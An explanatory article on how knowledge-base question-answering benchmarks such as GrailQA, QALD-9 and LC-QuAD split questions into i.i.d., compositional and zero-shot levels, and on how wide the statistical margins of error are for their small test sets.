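# What small and template-generated question-answering benchmarks can show about generalisation

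## What does it mean for a question-answering system to generalise?

Question answering is the task of answering questions asked in ordinary language. Some systems search for the answer in text, such as encyclopedia articles. Others look it up in a knowledge base, which stores facts as triples of an entity, a relation, and a second entity or a plain value such as a date. "France, capital, Paris" is one triple. Freebase, DBpedia and Wikidata, the public knowledge bases that appear most often in research, are large. The curated part of Freebase alone has 6,265 relations and more than 45 million entities, according to *Beyond I.I.D* (Gu, Sadler and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the now common division of questions into i.i.d., compositional and zero-shot.

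Researchers compare question-answering systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with reference answers. A high score should mean that a system can answer questions it was not trained on, but questions can be new in different ways. For a system trained on "Who directed *Jaws*?", the question "Who directed *Alien*?" changes only the film, while "Who composed the music for *Alien*?" involves a relation that may be absent from the training data. If a benchmark's test questions only swap one film title for another, a system can score very well without being tested on the harder task of answering questions about new relations.

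### From a question to an answer

Many systems that work over knowledge bases translate. They turn the question into a logical form, a formal query that a computer can run against the knowledge base, and whatever the query returns is the answer. Gu, Pahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Base Question Answering*, call this semantic parsing. A common query language is SPARQL. For "What is the capital of France?", a guide from SLV LAB (2025), at State Library Victoria, has the query over Wikidata:

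```
SELECT ?capital WHERE {
  wd:Q142 wdt:P36 ?capital .
}
```

Wikidata identifies things by codes, such as Q142 for France and P36 for the relation "capital". The term `?capital` is a variable, which the query engine fills in. SELECT names the variable whose value the user wants, and WHERE gives the triples that have to hold. The engine finds the one triple that begins with France and "capital" and returns its last member, Q90, which is Paris. The same pattern can return a list when the variable comes first, as in WDQS Tutorial's *Basic SPARQL query*, where a single line fetches the films in the Star Wars series.

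Schema items include relations such as "capital", classes such as country, theatre and rocket engine, and functions such as counting, "greater than" and "largest". France is not a schema item, and neither is a literal value such as 10,000. Freebase has over 8,000 relations and classes, whereas an ordinary relational database has a few dozen tables and columns. In their survey, Gu and colleagues give this difference as one reason why matching the words of a question to the right schema items is much harder over a knowledge base.

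### Training, testing and scoring

A developer trains a system on some of a benchmark's questions and tests it on others, and this division is called the split. The developer uses a smaller portion, the validation or development set, for tuning. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) write in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that for decades the only common requirement was that training and test data should differ. Researchers typically met this requirement by dividing the data at random. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that training and test questions come from the same pool.

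SimpleQuestions, a large Freebase benchmark, has more than 3,000 questions that ask where someone was born. If a random fifth of them are held out, the test measures whether a system that has seen about 2,400 birthplace questions can answer about 600 more. This is a useful and nontrivial test because names and wordings vary, but it doesn't show whether the system can handle relations that SimpleQuestions does not contain.

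Experiments on other language tasks suggest how much the split can affect accuracy. Larson and Shah (2026), in *Splytters*, trained the same kind of classifier on random splits and on splits that make the test set unlike the training set. Across five text-classification datasets, accuracy fell by up to 36.1 points, while control splits that kept the two sets alike changed it by at most half a point. But dissimilar splits did not always lower accuracy. On a dataset of film-review sentences, one method put mostly short sentences in the training set and long ones in the test set, and accuracy did not fall.

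Deliberately hostile splits are not necessarily too harsh. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) compared them with newly collected data and found that in four of seven tasks even these splits overestimated performance on the new samples. Random splits can overestimate it by a wide margin. On one task, BERT, an early pre-trained language model, removed 80% of a random baseline's errors under a random split, but only 45% on new samples from the same domain.

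Most papers on knowledge bases score systems by exact match, by F1, or by both. Exact match is the share of questions on which the system's output is identical to the reference. Gu and colleagues apply it to logical forms, and convert both queries into graphs first, so that a mere difference in the order of clauses does not count as an error. F1 applies to the set of answers and gives partial credit. If precision P is the share of the returned answers that are right, and recall R is the share of the right answers that the system returned, then

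F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the question is "Which countries border Switzerland?" The reference has five answers: Austria, France, Germany, Italy and Liechtenstein. A system that returns Austria, France, Germany and Belgium has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 3/5, so its F1 is about 0.67. Its exact match is zero. The benchmark's F1 is the average over all questions, and it is usually higher than exact match. The best system in the 2021 paper scored 58.0 on F1 and 50.6 on exact match. Partial credit explains some of such a gap, and wrong queries that happen to return the right answer can add to it, because they receive full F1.

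### The three levels

Gu and colleagues define their levels by the schema items in a question's logical form. Let S be the set of all schema items in the knowledge base, together with the functions of the query language. Let S_train be those that occur in at least one training question, and S_q those that occur in a test question q. Then:

- **I.i.d.:** S_q ⊆ S_train for every test question, and the test questions follow the training distribution.
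- **Compositional:** S_q ⊆ S_train, but no training question has the logical form of q.
- **Zero-shot:** at least one item of S_q lies outside S_train.

For example, suppose a training set has four questions: "Who directed *Jaws*?", "Where was Marie Curie born?", "Who was Mozart's father?" and "How many children did Bach have?". Ignoring classes, S_train is {director, place of birth, father, child, COUNT}.

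| Test question | S_q | Level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who directed *Alien*? | director | i.i.d. |
| Where was the director of *Alien* born? | director, place of birth | compositional |
| Who composed the music for *Alien*? | composer | zero-shot |

The training set has both relations of the compositional question, but never in one query. "How many films did Ridley Scott direct?" would be compositional too, since COUNT and "director" have not yet occurred together. A single unfamiliar item is enough to make a question zero-shot, so that level takes in both the very simple question about the composer and a long query with one new relation somewhere in the middle. (The term has nothing to do with prompting a language model without examples, which researchers also call zero-shot.)

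If the definition of the compositional level is read literally, one could argue that the logical form of "Who directed *Alien*?" is new as well, because it contains the film *Alien* and no training query does. Gu and colleagues built GrailQA, a Freebase benchmark of 64,331 questions, to test all three levels. They avoided this problem by comparing logical forms as patterns, in which one entity can stand in for another. For the zero-shot questions, they held out whole domains of Freebase, five for validation and ten for the test.

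Their first experiments show why the distinction matters. They ran one of their systems twice, once with BERT and once with GloVe, an older technique that gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. On i.i.d. questions the two versions performed similarly, with an F1 of 53.9 for BERT and 51.6 for GloVe. On compositional questions the scores were 36.0 and 18.5, and on zero-shot questions 29.3 and 3.1. A benchmark with a random split would have shown a gap of about two points between a system that can sometimes handle unfamiliar relations and one that almost never can.

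### Why not collect training questions until nothing is unfamiliar?

Gu and colleagues argue that i.i.d. data is neither attainable nor desirable for a large knowledge base. A developer would have to know the distribution of users' questions, which is hard to capture, and collect examples from an enormous space of possible combinations of relations. With 6,265 relations, there are about 39 million ordered pairs and 246 billion ordered triples. Most of these are nonsense, such as the capital of a date of birth, but if only one triple in ten thousand made sense, about 25 million would remain. GrailQA took 6,685 crowd workers, and its questions derive from 4,969 distinct logical forms and cover 3,720 relations, leaving about two in five relations without a question.

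Randomly sampling from such a space is undesirable because it wastes annotation budget. If a developer instead released the system, annotated whatever users asked, retrained it and repeated the process, users would still encounter failures in every round on the questions that annotators had not yet reached.

The counting argument is the weaker part of this, because real questions cluster. WebQuestions, a benchmark drawn from Google search logs, has 4,737 questions with annotated queries but only 794 distinct logical forms, and most of them use a single relation. If a product's users ask the same few kinds of question, its developer does not need to cover the whole space, and an i.i.d. score may be a fair guide. The point about the unknown user distribution is stronger, because a search log shows what people ask a search engine, and users of another product may well ask for other things.

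### What the levels leave out

Entities do not count as schema items, so a question about a famous entity and the same question about an obscure one belong to the same level. Gu and colleagues write that a good system should not succeed on "Where is the Trump tower?" and then fail on the same question about Tune Hotels, a small chain that operates mainly in Malaysia. Systems do fail in this way. The researchers examined 100 errors made by their best system and traced 33 to entity linking, the step that matches a name in the question to an entity in the knowledge base. For example, in "What is the belief of Mo?", the system mistook Mo, a religion, for the state of Missouri.

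Gu and colleagues also deliberately left wording out of the levels, so an i.i.d. question remains i.i.d. however oddly someone phrases it. They call variation in language "orthogonal" to the levels and collected several paraphrases of each question to test it separately.

The definitions also do not mention length. A query that joins two familiar relations and one that joins four are both compositional if their patterns are new, although every system in the 2021 experiments got rapidly worse as the number of relations rose. The level therefore does not capture the reasoning path, which is the route from the entities in the question to the answer. GrailQA has 44,340 questions with one relation but only 127 with four.

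Good results at all three levels do not guarantee good results on other datasets. In *Exploring the Reasons for Non-generalizability of KBQA systems*, Khosla, Dutt and colleagues (2023) tested models that had generalised impressively on GrailQA on other datasets, without further training, and found a significant drop in performance. Gu and colleagues had earlier found a similar drop. Even with the correct entities supplied, their system reached an F1 of 43 on WebQuestions after training on GrailQA alone, compared with 67 after training on WebQuestions itself.

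### Do the levels build on one another?

Gu and colleagues present the levels as rising expectations: a model should at least handle i.i.d. questions, then new combinations, and ideally new schema items. Jiang and Usbeck (2022), who applied the levels to 25 existing datasets in *Knowledge Graph Question Answering Datasets and Their Generalizability*, write twice that the levels "do build on each other" but later contradict this by writing that they "do not depend on each other". The levels are separate categories of questions, since a question with an unseen schema item is zero-shot and cannot also be compositional. The abilities they require partly overlap, though. A zero-shot question with several relations also requires recombination, but one with a single new relation and nothing else does not.

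The three levels (i.i.d., compositional and zero-shot) also have no fixed order of difficulty. *TARGA* (2024) describes a system that generates its own examples for each question and does not use the benchmark's training set, so every question is equally new to it. On GrailQA its F1 was 62.2 on compositional questions, 68.4 on i.i.d. and 71.7 on zero-shot. The compositional questions also had the longest queries on average and the zero-shot questions the shortest. Recent systems often do better on zero-shot questions too. In *GAPD* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-5.3-codex scored 64.3 on i.i.d., 65.6 on compositional and 79.6 on zero-shot questions, and the best fine-tuned system in *Schema-Anchored Latent Reasoning for Semantic Parsing-Based Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2026) scored 80.85 on compositional and 84.08 on zero-shot questions. But on the leaderboard of DKI Lab's *GrailQA* page, which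 uses a hidden test set, the top system does better on compositional questions (85.1) than on zero-shot ones (80.8), while the 2021 baseline does slightly worse on them (53.9 and 55.7). The difficulty of a level depends on which questions happen to be in it and on how much a system relies on its training data.

Jiang and Usbeck also restate the definitions, but not quite equivalently. In their wording, a compositional question has familiar relations and classes but an operator, such as COUNT, that is absent from training. Gu and colleagues would call that question zero-shot, because they count functions as schema items. It also fits Jiang and Usbeck's own definition of zero-shot. This difference has affected later work. Egami, Ohta and colleagues (2026) kept COUNT, MIN, "<" and a few other operators out of the training set of *HOME-KGQA*, a benchmark about household activities, and called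 the result a test of compositional generalisation.

The procedure that Jiang and Usbeck actually ran is closer to the original. It labels a question zero-shot if any schema item is new, compositional if the items are familiar but their set is new, and i.i.d. otherwise. But sets don't record order or repetition. "Who was the father of Mozart's father?" has the same set, {father}, as "Who was Mozart's father?", so the procedure would label it i.i.d., while Gu and colleagues' definition makes it compositional. The procedure's shares of i.i.d. questions are therefore, if anything, too high.

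## Which kinds of question do the standard benchmarks contain?

Test questions are not labelled as i.i.d., compositional or zero-shot, so finding how many of each a benchmark contains means comparing the query behind each test question with the queries in the training set. Jiang and Usbeck wrote a program that does this and ran it on the published splits of eight datasets. The program's rules classify some questions differently from the original definitions.

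### How the program labels a question

The program starts with the training set. From each query it extracts the relations, the classes, COUNT and comparisons such as "<" and "!=". It drops repetitions, sorts what is left and stores the result as one entry in a dictionary. Jiang and Usbeck give the example "How many countries are on the continent of North America?" Its query over Wikidata counts the things that satisfy two triples: they are an instance of (P31) country (Q6256), and their continent (P30) is North America (Q49). The dictionary entry is (COUNT, P30, P31). The program then takes each test question in turn:

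1. It extracts the schema items of the test query in the same way.
2. If the dictionary already has an entry with exactly these items, the question is i.i.d.
3. If there is no such entry and at least one item occurs nowhere in the training set, the question is zero-shot.
4. If there is no such entry but every item occurs somewhere in the training set, the question is compositional.

Suppose the North America question is in the training set. Then "How many countries are on the continent of Africa?" is i.i.d. "How many countries use the euro?" needs the relation "currency", so it is zero-shot if no training query contains that relation. "Which countries are on the continent of Africa?" has no COUNT, so its set is {P30, P31}. Unless another training query has the same set, the program labels this question compositional, although it is simpler than the North America question.

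Comparing sets hides not only repetition, as in the question about the father of Mozart's father, but also direction. Take the relations "director" (P57) and "place of birth" (P19), with names in place of entity codes:

```
Where was the director of Alien born?
  Alien    P57 ?person .   ?person P19 ?answer .

Which films did people born in London direct?
  ?answer  P57 ?person .   ?person P19 London .
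```

The first query goes from a film to a person to a place, and the second goes from a place to a person to a film. Both use the same set of properties, {P19, P57}. If only the first is in the training set, the program labels the second i.i.d., but Gu and colleagues would call it compositional because they compare whole logical forms.

The dictionary entry for the North America example also omits Q6256, the code for "country", even though "country" is a class and Jiang and Usbeck count classes as schema items. Wikidata gives classes and entities the same kind of code, so a simple pattern cannot distinguish "country" from "North America". If the program handles every Wikidata query this way, "How many lakes are on the continent of North America?" would be classed as i.i.d. even if no training question is about lakes. Like the comparison of sets, this inflates the i.i.d. group.

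### The survey of 25 datasets

Jiang and Usbeck examined 25 datasets published between 2013 and 2021. They classified eight by running the program and six from the literature: WebQuestions, WebQuestionsSP (WebQuestions with queries added), SimpleQuestions, ComplexWebQuestions, GraphQuestions and GrailQA. They could not classify the other eleven because they lacked either SPARQL queries or a valid split into training and test questions. These include MetaQA, a dataset of questions about films, and several datasets about dates and periods, such as TimeQuestions and CronQuestions.

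The paper gives percentages for eight datasets, which differ slightly from the eight that the program tested. GrailQA's percentages come from the paper that introduced it. Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), which the program did test, has ticks for i.i.d. and compositional questions but no percentages.

| Dataset | Knowledge base | I.i.d. | Compositional | Zero-shot | Number of test questions, in the same order |
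| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30M Factoid QA | Freebase | 100% | 0% | 0% | not given |
| SimpleQuestionsWikidata | Wikidata | 100% | 0% | 0% | not given |
| SimpleDBpediaQA | DBpedia | 100% | 0% | 0% | not given |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | Wikidata | 76.5% | 15.7% | 7.8% | 4,624 / 948 / 472 |
| Compositional Wikidata Questions | Wikidata | 49.2% | 50.9% | 0% | not given |
| LC-QuAD 1.0 | DBpedia | 43.4% | 55.9% | 0.7% | 434 / 559 / 7 |
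| QALD-9 | DBpedia | 30.7% | 35.3% | 34.0% | 46 / 53 / 51 |
| GrailQA (copied from its paper) | Freebase | 25% | 25% | 50% | about 3,300 / 3,300 / 6,600 |

Of the 14 datasets with a label in Jiang and Usbeck's survey, seven have compositional questions and seven do not. Among the eight that the program tested, five have them. These entries do not support the survey's conclusion that most of the datasets cannot be used to evaluate compositional generalisation, though Egami and colleagues later cited the survey as having demonstrated it. Only four datasets, LC-QuAD 1.0, LC-QuAD 2.0, QALD-9 and GrailQA, have a tick for zero-shot questions, and a tick means only that at least one such question exists.

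The three datasets at the top of the table consist of questions with a single relation, which is how Jiang and Usbeck explain their pure i.i.d. result. Questions with one relation can't be compositional, because there is nothing to combine, but they can still be zero-shot if the relation is new. Jiang and Usbeck judged from the literature that SimpleQuestions has no zero-shot questions, but it does have some. *Learning Representation Mapping for Relation Detection in Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2019) reports that 161 of the 21,687 test questions in SimpleQuestions, or 0.74%, use a relation that is absent from the training set. LC-QuAD 1.0 has almost the same share, from only seven questions, but it got a tick for zero-shot because Jiang and Usbeck counted its questions instead of relying on descriptions.

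The high share of compositional questions in LC-QuAD 1.0, which was generated from templates, is probably due to how the templates were filled. According to *DBLP-QuAD* (Banerjee, Awale and colleagues, 2023), they had blanks for relations as well as for entities. A test question can therefore pair two familiar relations for the first time inside a pattern that occurs many times in the training set. The program correctly labels such a question compositional under the definition, although only the pairing is new.

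The survey gives the wrong test set size for LC-QuAD 2.0. Jiang and Usbeck report 6,633 questions, but the three groups add up to 6,044, and the percentages fit only the smaller total. They probably swapped this number with the one in the row below, which describes a version they had divided differently. That row gives 24,177 training and 6,044 test questions, which add up to the dataset's 30,221 questions. *FRASE* (2025) independently gives a similar size for the original test set, 6,046 questions out of 30,225. The error therefore does not affect the shares in the table above.

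### Two datasets called CWQ

Jiang and Usbeck's survey names CFQ and "CWQ", meaning Compositional Wikidata Questions, as the exceptions that were designed to measure compositional ability. Other papers, including Egami and colleagues and *OpCredit* (2026), use the same abbreviation for ComplexWebQuestions, which the survey lists as having neither compositional nor zero-shot questions. A reader who confuses the two will wrongly think the survey lists ComplexWebQuestions as compositional. *OpCredit* also describes ComplexWebQuestions as an extension of WebQuestionsSP "with compositional questions", but there the word means questions built from several parts, whether or not the training set has the same combination.

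Compositional Wikidata Questions is a conversion of CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions, mostly about films, generated from grammar rules. In *Compositional Generalization in Multilingual Semantic Parsing over Wikidata*, Cui, Aralikatte and colleagues mapped CFQ's 51 relations and classes to Wikidata, looked for new entities that fit each query, and kept the 124,187 questions for which this worked. They also kept CFQ's splits. The best known of these maximise the difference between the combinations in the training and test sets while keeping the individual building blocks about equally frequent in both, which is why the dataset has no zero-shot questions.

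It is harder to explain why 49% of the test questions are i.i.d. If Jiang and Usbeck used one of these splits, every test question should contain some new combination, but comparing only the sets of relations would hide many of them. For example, CFQ has questions about whether a company was founded by one person, by another person and by the star of a certain film. Each additional founder changes the query without changing its set of relations. With so few relations in the whole dataset, many different queries must share a set. Alternatively, Jiang and Usbeck may have tested an ordinary random split, in which case the 49% would need no special explanation.

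### Why the two papers disagree about QALD

Gu and colleagues had published their own comparison of six datasets a year earlier. They counted the questions in each dataset and its canonical logical forms, which are the distinct query patterns left after ignoring particular entities and values. They also stated which kind of generalisation each dataset assumes.

| Dataset | Questions | Canonical logical forms | Gu and colleagues | Jiang and Usbeck |
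| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebQuestions | 4,737 | 794 | i.i.d. | i.i.d. (judged) |
| SimpleQuestions | 108,442 | 2,004 | i.i.d. | i.i.d. (judged) |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 34,689 | 6,236 | i.i.d. | i.i.d. (judged) |
| GraphQuestions | 5,166 | 500 | compositional | i.i.d. and compositional (judged) |
| QALD | 558 | 558 | compositional | all three (measured) |
| GrailQA | 64,331 | 4,969 | all three | all three (judged) |

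The clearest disagreement is over QALD, a series of small benchmarks whose questions experts write by hand. Gu and colleagues credit it with only compositional questions, while the program found that 51 of the 150 questions in its test set were zero-shot. Both can be right, because Gu and colleagues describe what a dataset was designed to test, while Jiang and Usbeck record what it contains. Gu and colleagues note that datasets other than GrailQA probably have some test questions with unseen schema items, but they consider this insufficient for a systematic evaluation because nobody chose the questions for that purpose.

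QALD-9 has many zero-shot questions largely because it is small. Its training set has only 408 questions, and the whole dataset uses 254 relations, about one for every two questions. The organisers also write a new test set for each edition, so many test questions will contain something that the training set lacks. SimpleQuestions, by contrast, has 54 questions per relation, so unseen relations are rare. A large share of zero-shot questions can therefore reflect a small training set as much as careful design.

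The effect of comparing sets is clearer in the i.i.d. column of QALD-9. According to Gu and colleagues, QALD's 558 questions have 558 canonical logical forms. If that count is right, no test question in QALD-9 has its logical form in the training set, and every test question whose schema items all appear in the training set is compositional by the original definition. The program nevertheless labels 46 test questions i.i.d., because some training query has the same items in another arrangement. By the original definition, QALD-9 would have 99 compositional questions, 51 zero-shot questions and no i.i.d. questions.

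GraphQuestions raises the same issue. Its makers split the data by logical form, which should leave no i.i.d. questions in the test set, but Jiang and Usbeck still give it a tick for i.i.d. Perhaps this is because they assume in their introduction that a compositional test set also meets the i.i.d. condition.

The entries based on judgement matter most in practice because they concern some of the most widely used test sets. *OpCredit*, published in October 2026, uses WebQuestionsSP, ComplexWebQuestions and GrailQA. *GAPD* uses WebQuestionsSP, GraphQuestions and GrailQA, and *Beyond Seen Data* (2025) presents WebQuestionsSP as its i.i.d. test. WebQuestionsSP and ComplexWebQuestions both come with queries, so it should be possible to count their i.i.d. questions. The share would probably be below 100%. ComplexWebQuestions averages between five and six questions per canonical logical form, and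 a random split of such data will leave some patterns only in the test set.

The label also depends on what else a system trains on. *OpCredit* describes a training set that pools WebQuestionsSP with ComplexWebQuestions, which was built by extending WebQuestionsSP queries. If a WebQuestionsSP test question uses a relation missing from its own training set, that relation may still appear in the ComplexWebQuestions training data. Pooling can also add near-copies of test questions, and *OpCredit* excludes every training example that shares its source question with an evaluation example. Any published breakdown of question types applies only to the training set used to measure it.

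### How GrailQA gets its mix

GrailQA is the only dataset in the survey designed for all three levels. Gu and colleagues started from queries instead of questions. An algorithm generated query patterns from the Freebase schema, each with up to four relations and at most one function, such as counting, and filled each pattern with one suitable set of entities. A graduate student checked every resulting query and kept the 86.5% that a real user could plausibly ask. A student then wrote a plain English question for each of these, and another student checked it.

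Crowd workers then reworded each question until it had five valid paraphrases. Other workers rejected 17.4% of the paraphrases because they were not fluent or changed the meaning. The researchers then had 4,969 canonical logical forms and 29,457 wordings. They produced 64,331 questions from these by putting other entities into the logical forms and combining the results with the different wordings. Each time they drew a wording, they divided its chance of being drawn again by ten to avoid repeating the same sentence too often.

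Each canonical logical form therefore accounts for about 13 questions on average. With a random split, almost every test question would have differed from some training question only in its entities and wording. The large number of questions would have made the benchmark look more varied than it was.

Gu and colleagues avoided this by choosing test questions separately for each level. Freebase groups its relations and classes into domains, such as spaceflight or American football, and GrailQA covers 86 of them. Half of the validation and test questions come from domains absent from the training set, such as "What home games did the Oakland Raiders play?", since the training set has nothing on American football. Another quarter have canonical logical forms absent from the training set, and the last quarter are a random sample from the same pool as the training questions. The researchers also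 required every schema item in these last two groups to occur in the training set. GrailQA has 44,337 training, 6,763 validation and 13,231 test questions.

The researchers chose the 25/25/50 mix rather than estimating it from what users ask. Holding out whole domains is also a stricter test than holding out single relations. If only "home team" were missing from the training set, a system could still learn how people talk about games and seasons from other football questions. In GrailQA, it can't learn this from the training data.

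Jiang and Usbeck write that they measured whether GrailQA follows its own definitions and showed that it does not. Yet they report no measured shares for GrailQA, and they state in a note to their table of percentages that they copied the figures. Their claim may still be true, but readers cannot check it from the paper.

### What newer benchmarks report

A test can be undemanding even when some material is withheld from training. Banerjee and colleagues generated 10,000 questions about computer science publications from 98 templates and kept 20 of the templates out of the training set, explicitly to allow for all three levels of generalisation. But they used all 98 for the test set, so most test questions came from familiar templates. The test set is 81.2% i.i.d., 15.1% compositional and 3.8% zero-shot. The compositional and zero-shot questions together make up about 19%, close to the proportion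 of templates withheld from training. The knowledge base also has only 11 relations, which leaves little room for unseen ones.

Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025), in *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, went much further. They used a language model, GPT-4.1, to generate a benchmark called GTSQA from Wikidata, with 30,477 training and 1,622 test questions. The training questions use 200 relations and the test questions 362. The researchers sort the test set as follows:

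| Group | Test questions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar relations and familiar shape | 300 | 18.5% |
| Unfamiliar shape | 767 | 47.3% |
| Familiar shape, unfamiliar relation | 555 | 34.2% |

"Shape" here means the layout of the facts that lead to the answer: how many entities the question starts from, how many steps each path takes and where the paths meet. For example, 139 test questions start from two entities and need two steps from each, a layout that no training question has. The share of questions with unseen relations is given in the paper's text as 37.2%, not 34.2%. The difference is about 48 questions, which presumably have both a new shape and a new relation.

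These groups resemble the three levels but do not match them. If a test question has a familiar shape but combines two familiar relations for the first time, Cattaneo and colleagues count it as in-distribution, while Gu and colleagues would call it compositional. The roughly 48 questions with both novelties would be zero-shot under the original definition. Still, readers can use the counts to see which kinds of question contribute to a GTSQA score, and Cattaneo and colleagues ensured that each group has at least 45 questions for every shape it applies to.

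Others have built test sets around a single level or fixed each level's share in advance. *CompoST* (2025) covers only compositional questions, in three datasets of 2,803 question–query pairs each. Egami and colleagues made separate i.i.d. and compositional versions of their household benchmark, each with 350 training and 700 test questions, though the compositional version is zero-shot by the original definition. *R^2-CoD* (2025) uses Jiang and Usbeck's method to build development and test sets with equal shares of the three levels.

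Researchers also still label datasets by level of generalisation without giving the share of questions at each level. Shim, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Which bird does not have wings*, took questions with at least two conditions from GrailQA and GraphQuestions and negated one condition in each, for example by asking for rockets that a given company did not produce. They describe the resulting dataset, which has 1,214 test questions, as "zero-shot, compositional", but their overview of the datasets does not give the number of questions at each level.

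## How much can a small test set show?

Only 51 of the 150 test questions in QALD-9 and seven of the 1,000 in LC-QuAD 1.0 are zero-shot. If the benchmarks had contained other questions of the same kind, every system's score would have been slightly different. The size of this variation depends mainly on the number of questions and is simple to calculate.

### The margin of error of one score

Suppose a system would answer a share p of all questions of some kind correctly, and a test contains n such questions, each an independent draw. Score an answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A single score then has mean p and variance

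p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The variances of independent scores add up, so the total over n questions has variance np(1 − p). The accuracy is this total divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error (SE), the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

In about 95% of tests on randomly drawn questions, the measured accuracy is within 1.96 standard errors of the system's true accuracy. At 50% accuracy on 150 questions, the standard error is 4.1 points, so a system that scores 50% on QALD-9 might have a true accuracy between about 42% and 58%. Halving this margin takes four times as many questions.

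For two systems tested on separate sets of questions, the variances add up again:

SE of the difference = √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B).

The standard error of the difference between scores on two separate tests is 1.4 times that of one score if the accuracies and test sizes are equal. The following margins are calculated from the published question counts, assuming 50% accuracy, and do not come from the benchmarks' own papers.

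| Test questions | n | 95% margin for one system | Difference needed between two independent systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QALD-9, zero-shot | 51 | ±13.7 points | 19.4 points |
| QALD-9, all | 150 | ±8.0 | 11.3 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0, zero-shot | 472 | ±4.5 | 6.4 |
| LC-QuAD 1.0, all | 1,000 | ±3.1 | 4.4 |
| GrailQA, all | 13,231 | ±0.9 | 1.2 |

F1 gives partial credit, so its scores vary less than right-or-wrong scores with the same average. The formula above therefore gives margins that are too wide for F1, as Miller (2024) notes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to statistics for testing language models. Miller recommends computing the variance from the individual question scores instead.

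These margins matter only to someone who wants to know about more than the 150 questions in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is accuracy on the fixed list of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is accuracy across all questions like them. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim that a system generalises is about generalized accuracy, so it needs the wider margin.

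### One right answer out of seven

Jiang and Usbeck tested three systems on LC-QuAD 1.0 and scored each one at each level of generalisation. On the zero-shot questions, BART, a language model trained to write queries, scored 14.29%. HGNet, which first outlines a query and then fills it in, scored 40%, and the template-based TeBaQA scored zero.

BART's 14.29% is one right answer out of seven. The usual formula for a 95% interval puts its true accuracy between −12% and 40%, but accuracy can't be negative. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this by including only accuracies compatible with the result, and runs from 0.4% to 58%. A system with a true accuracy of 0.4% would get one or more of seven questions right only 2.5% of the time, and a system with a true accuracy of 58% would get one or fewer right only 2.5% of the time. TeBaQA got all seven questions wrong. The usual formula gives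 it a margin of zero, which would mean that it can never succeed, while the exact interval reaches up to 41%.

HGNet's 40% on the seven zero-shot questions doesn't match any whole number of right answers, since two would be 28.57% and three would be 42.86%. Partial credit can't explain it, because the paper also reports 40% for Hits@1, which only counts whether the system's first answer is right. Two out of five would give 40%. HGNet's overall Hits@1 of 52.14% doesn't match a whole number out of 1,000 either. BART's results do, with 123 of 434 i.i.d. questions right, 100 of 559 compositional and one of seven zero-shot, which make 224 of 1,000, its reported 22.4%. Some of the test questions, including two zero-shot ones, were probably missing from HGNet's evaluation. If so, its apparent lead of 26 points over BART is the difference between two out of five and one out of seven. By Fisher's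 exact test, which suits such small counts, a difference at least this unusual would occur about half the time between equally good systems.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracies and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. The usual formula, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large n, did badly on small tests. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100%, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. They consider the exact interval too cautious. The recommended intervals are still wide for BART's one out of seven, at 3% to 51% for Wilson and 3% to 53% for the Bayesian interval.

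### Comparing systems on the same questions

Researchers usually test two systems on the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. If the test happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall, but their difference may hardly change. The variance of the difference between scores A and B is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), and the covariance is positive when the two systems tend to succeed on the same questions.

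For right-or-wrong answers, only the questions on which exactly one system is right tell the two apart. Let D be the share of such questions and d the difference in accuracy. On each question the difference between the scores is 1, 0 or −1, and its square is 1 on a share D of them. The variance is the mean square minus the squared mean, so

paired SE = √((D − d²)/n).

Two unrelated systems with 50% accuracy would disagree on half the questions, which gives the 11 points in the table. If they disagree on only 20%, the threshold on 150 questions falls to about 7 points, and at 10% to about 5. An exact test is slightly stricter. If the systems disagree on 30 of the 150 questions (20%), one has to win at least 21 of them, a gap of 12 questions, or 8 points. On LC-QuAD's seven zero-shot questions, one system would have to win at least six and lose none.

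Running a system repeatedly can reduce the uncertainty further. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this "prediction noise" from the "data noise" that comes from the choice of questions. The paper's example is HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, slightly more than QALD-9 has. At 50% accuracy, two typical language models must differ by 11 points in an unpaired comparison and 8 in a paired one. If the researcher also averages over many answers to each question, 2 to 4 points are enough. But averaging removes only prediction noise, so it does not help with a parser that always writes the same query for the same question, where the only remedy is more questions.

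Pairing also cannot help when comparing one system's scores at different levels, the comparison that matters most for generalisation, because each level has its own questions. On QALD-9, Jiang and Usbeck report that TeBaQA's first answer was right on 19.57% of i.i.d. questions, 9.43% of compositional questions and 13.73% of zero-shot questions. These percentages correspond to 9 of 46, 5 of 53 and 7 of 51 questions. The zero-shot and compositional results differ by only two correct answers, which is weak evidence that the system handles unfamiliar relations better than new combinations of familiar ones. The 10-point drop from i.i.d. to compositional questions is larger, but it has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

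### Power, and what a missing difference means

If the true difference is 8 points and the threshold is also 8 points, the measured difference will fall below the threshold about half the time by chance, so the test won't reliably detect it. The probability that a test detects a real difference is its statistical power, and researchers commonly aim for at least 80%. This requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96. On QALD-9, with disagreement on 20% of the questions, that is about 10 points.

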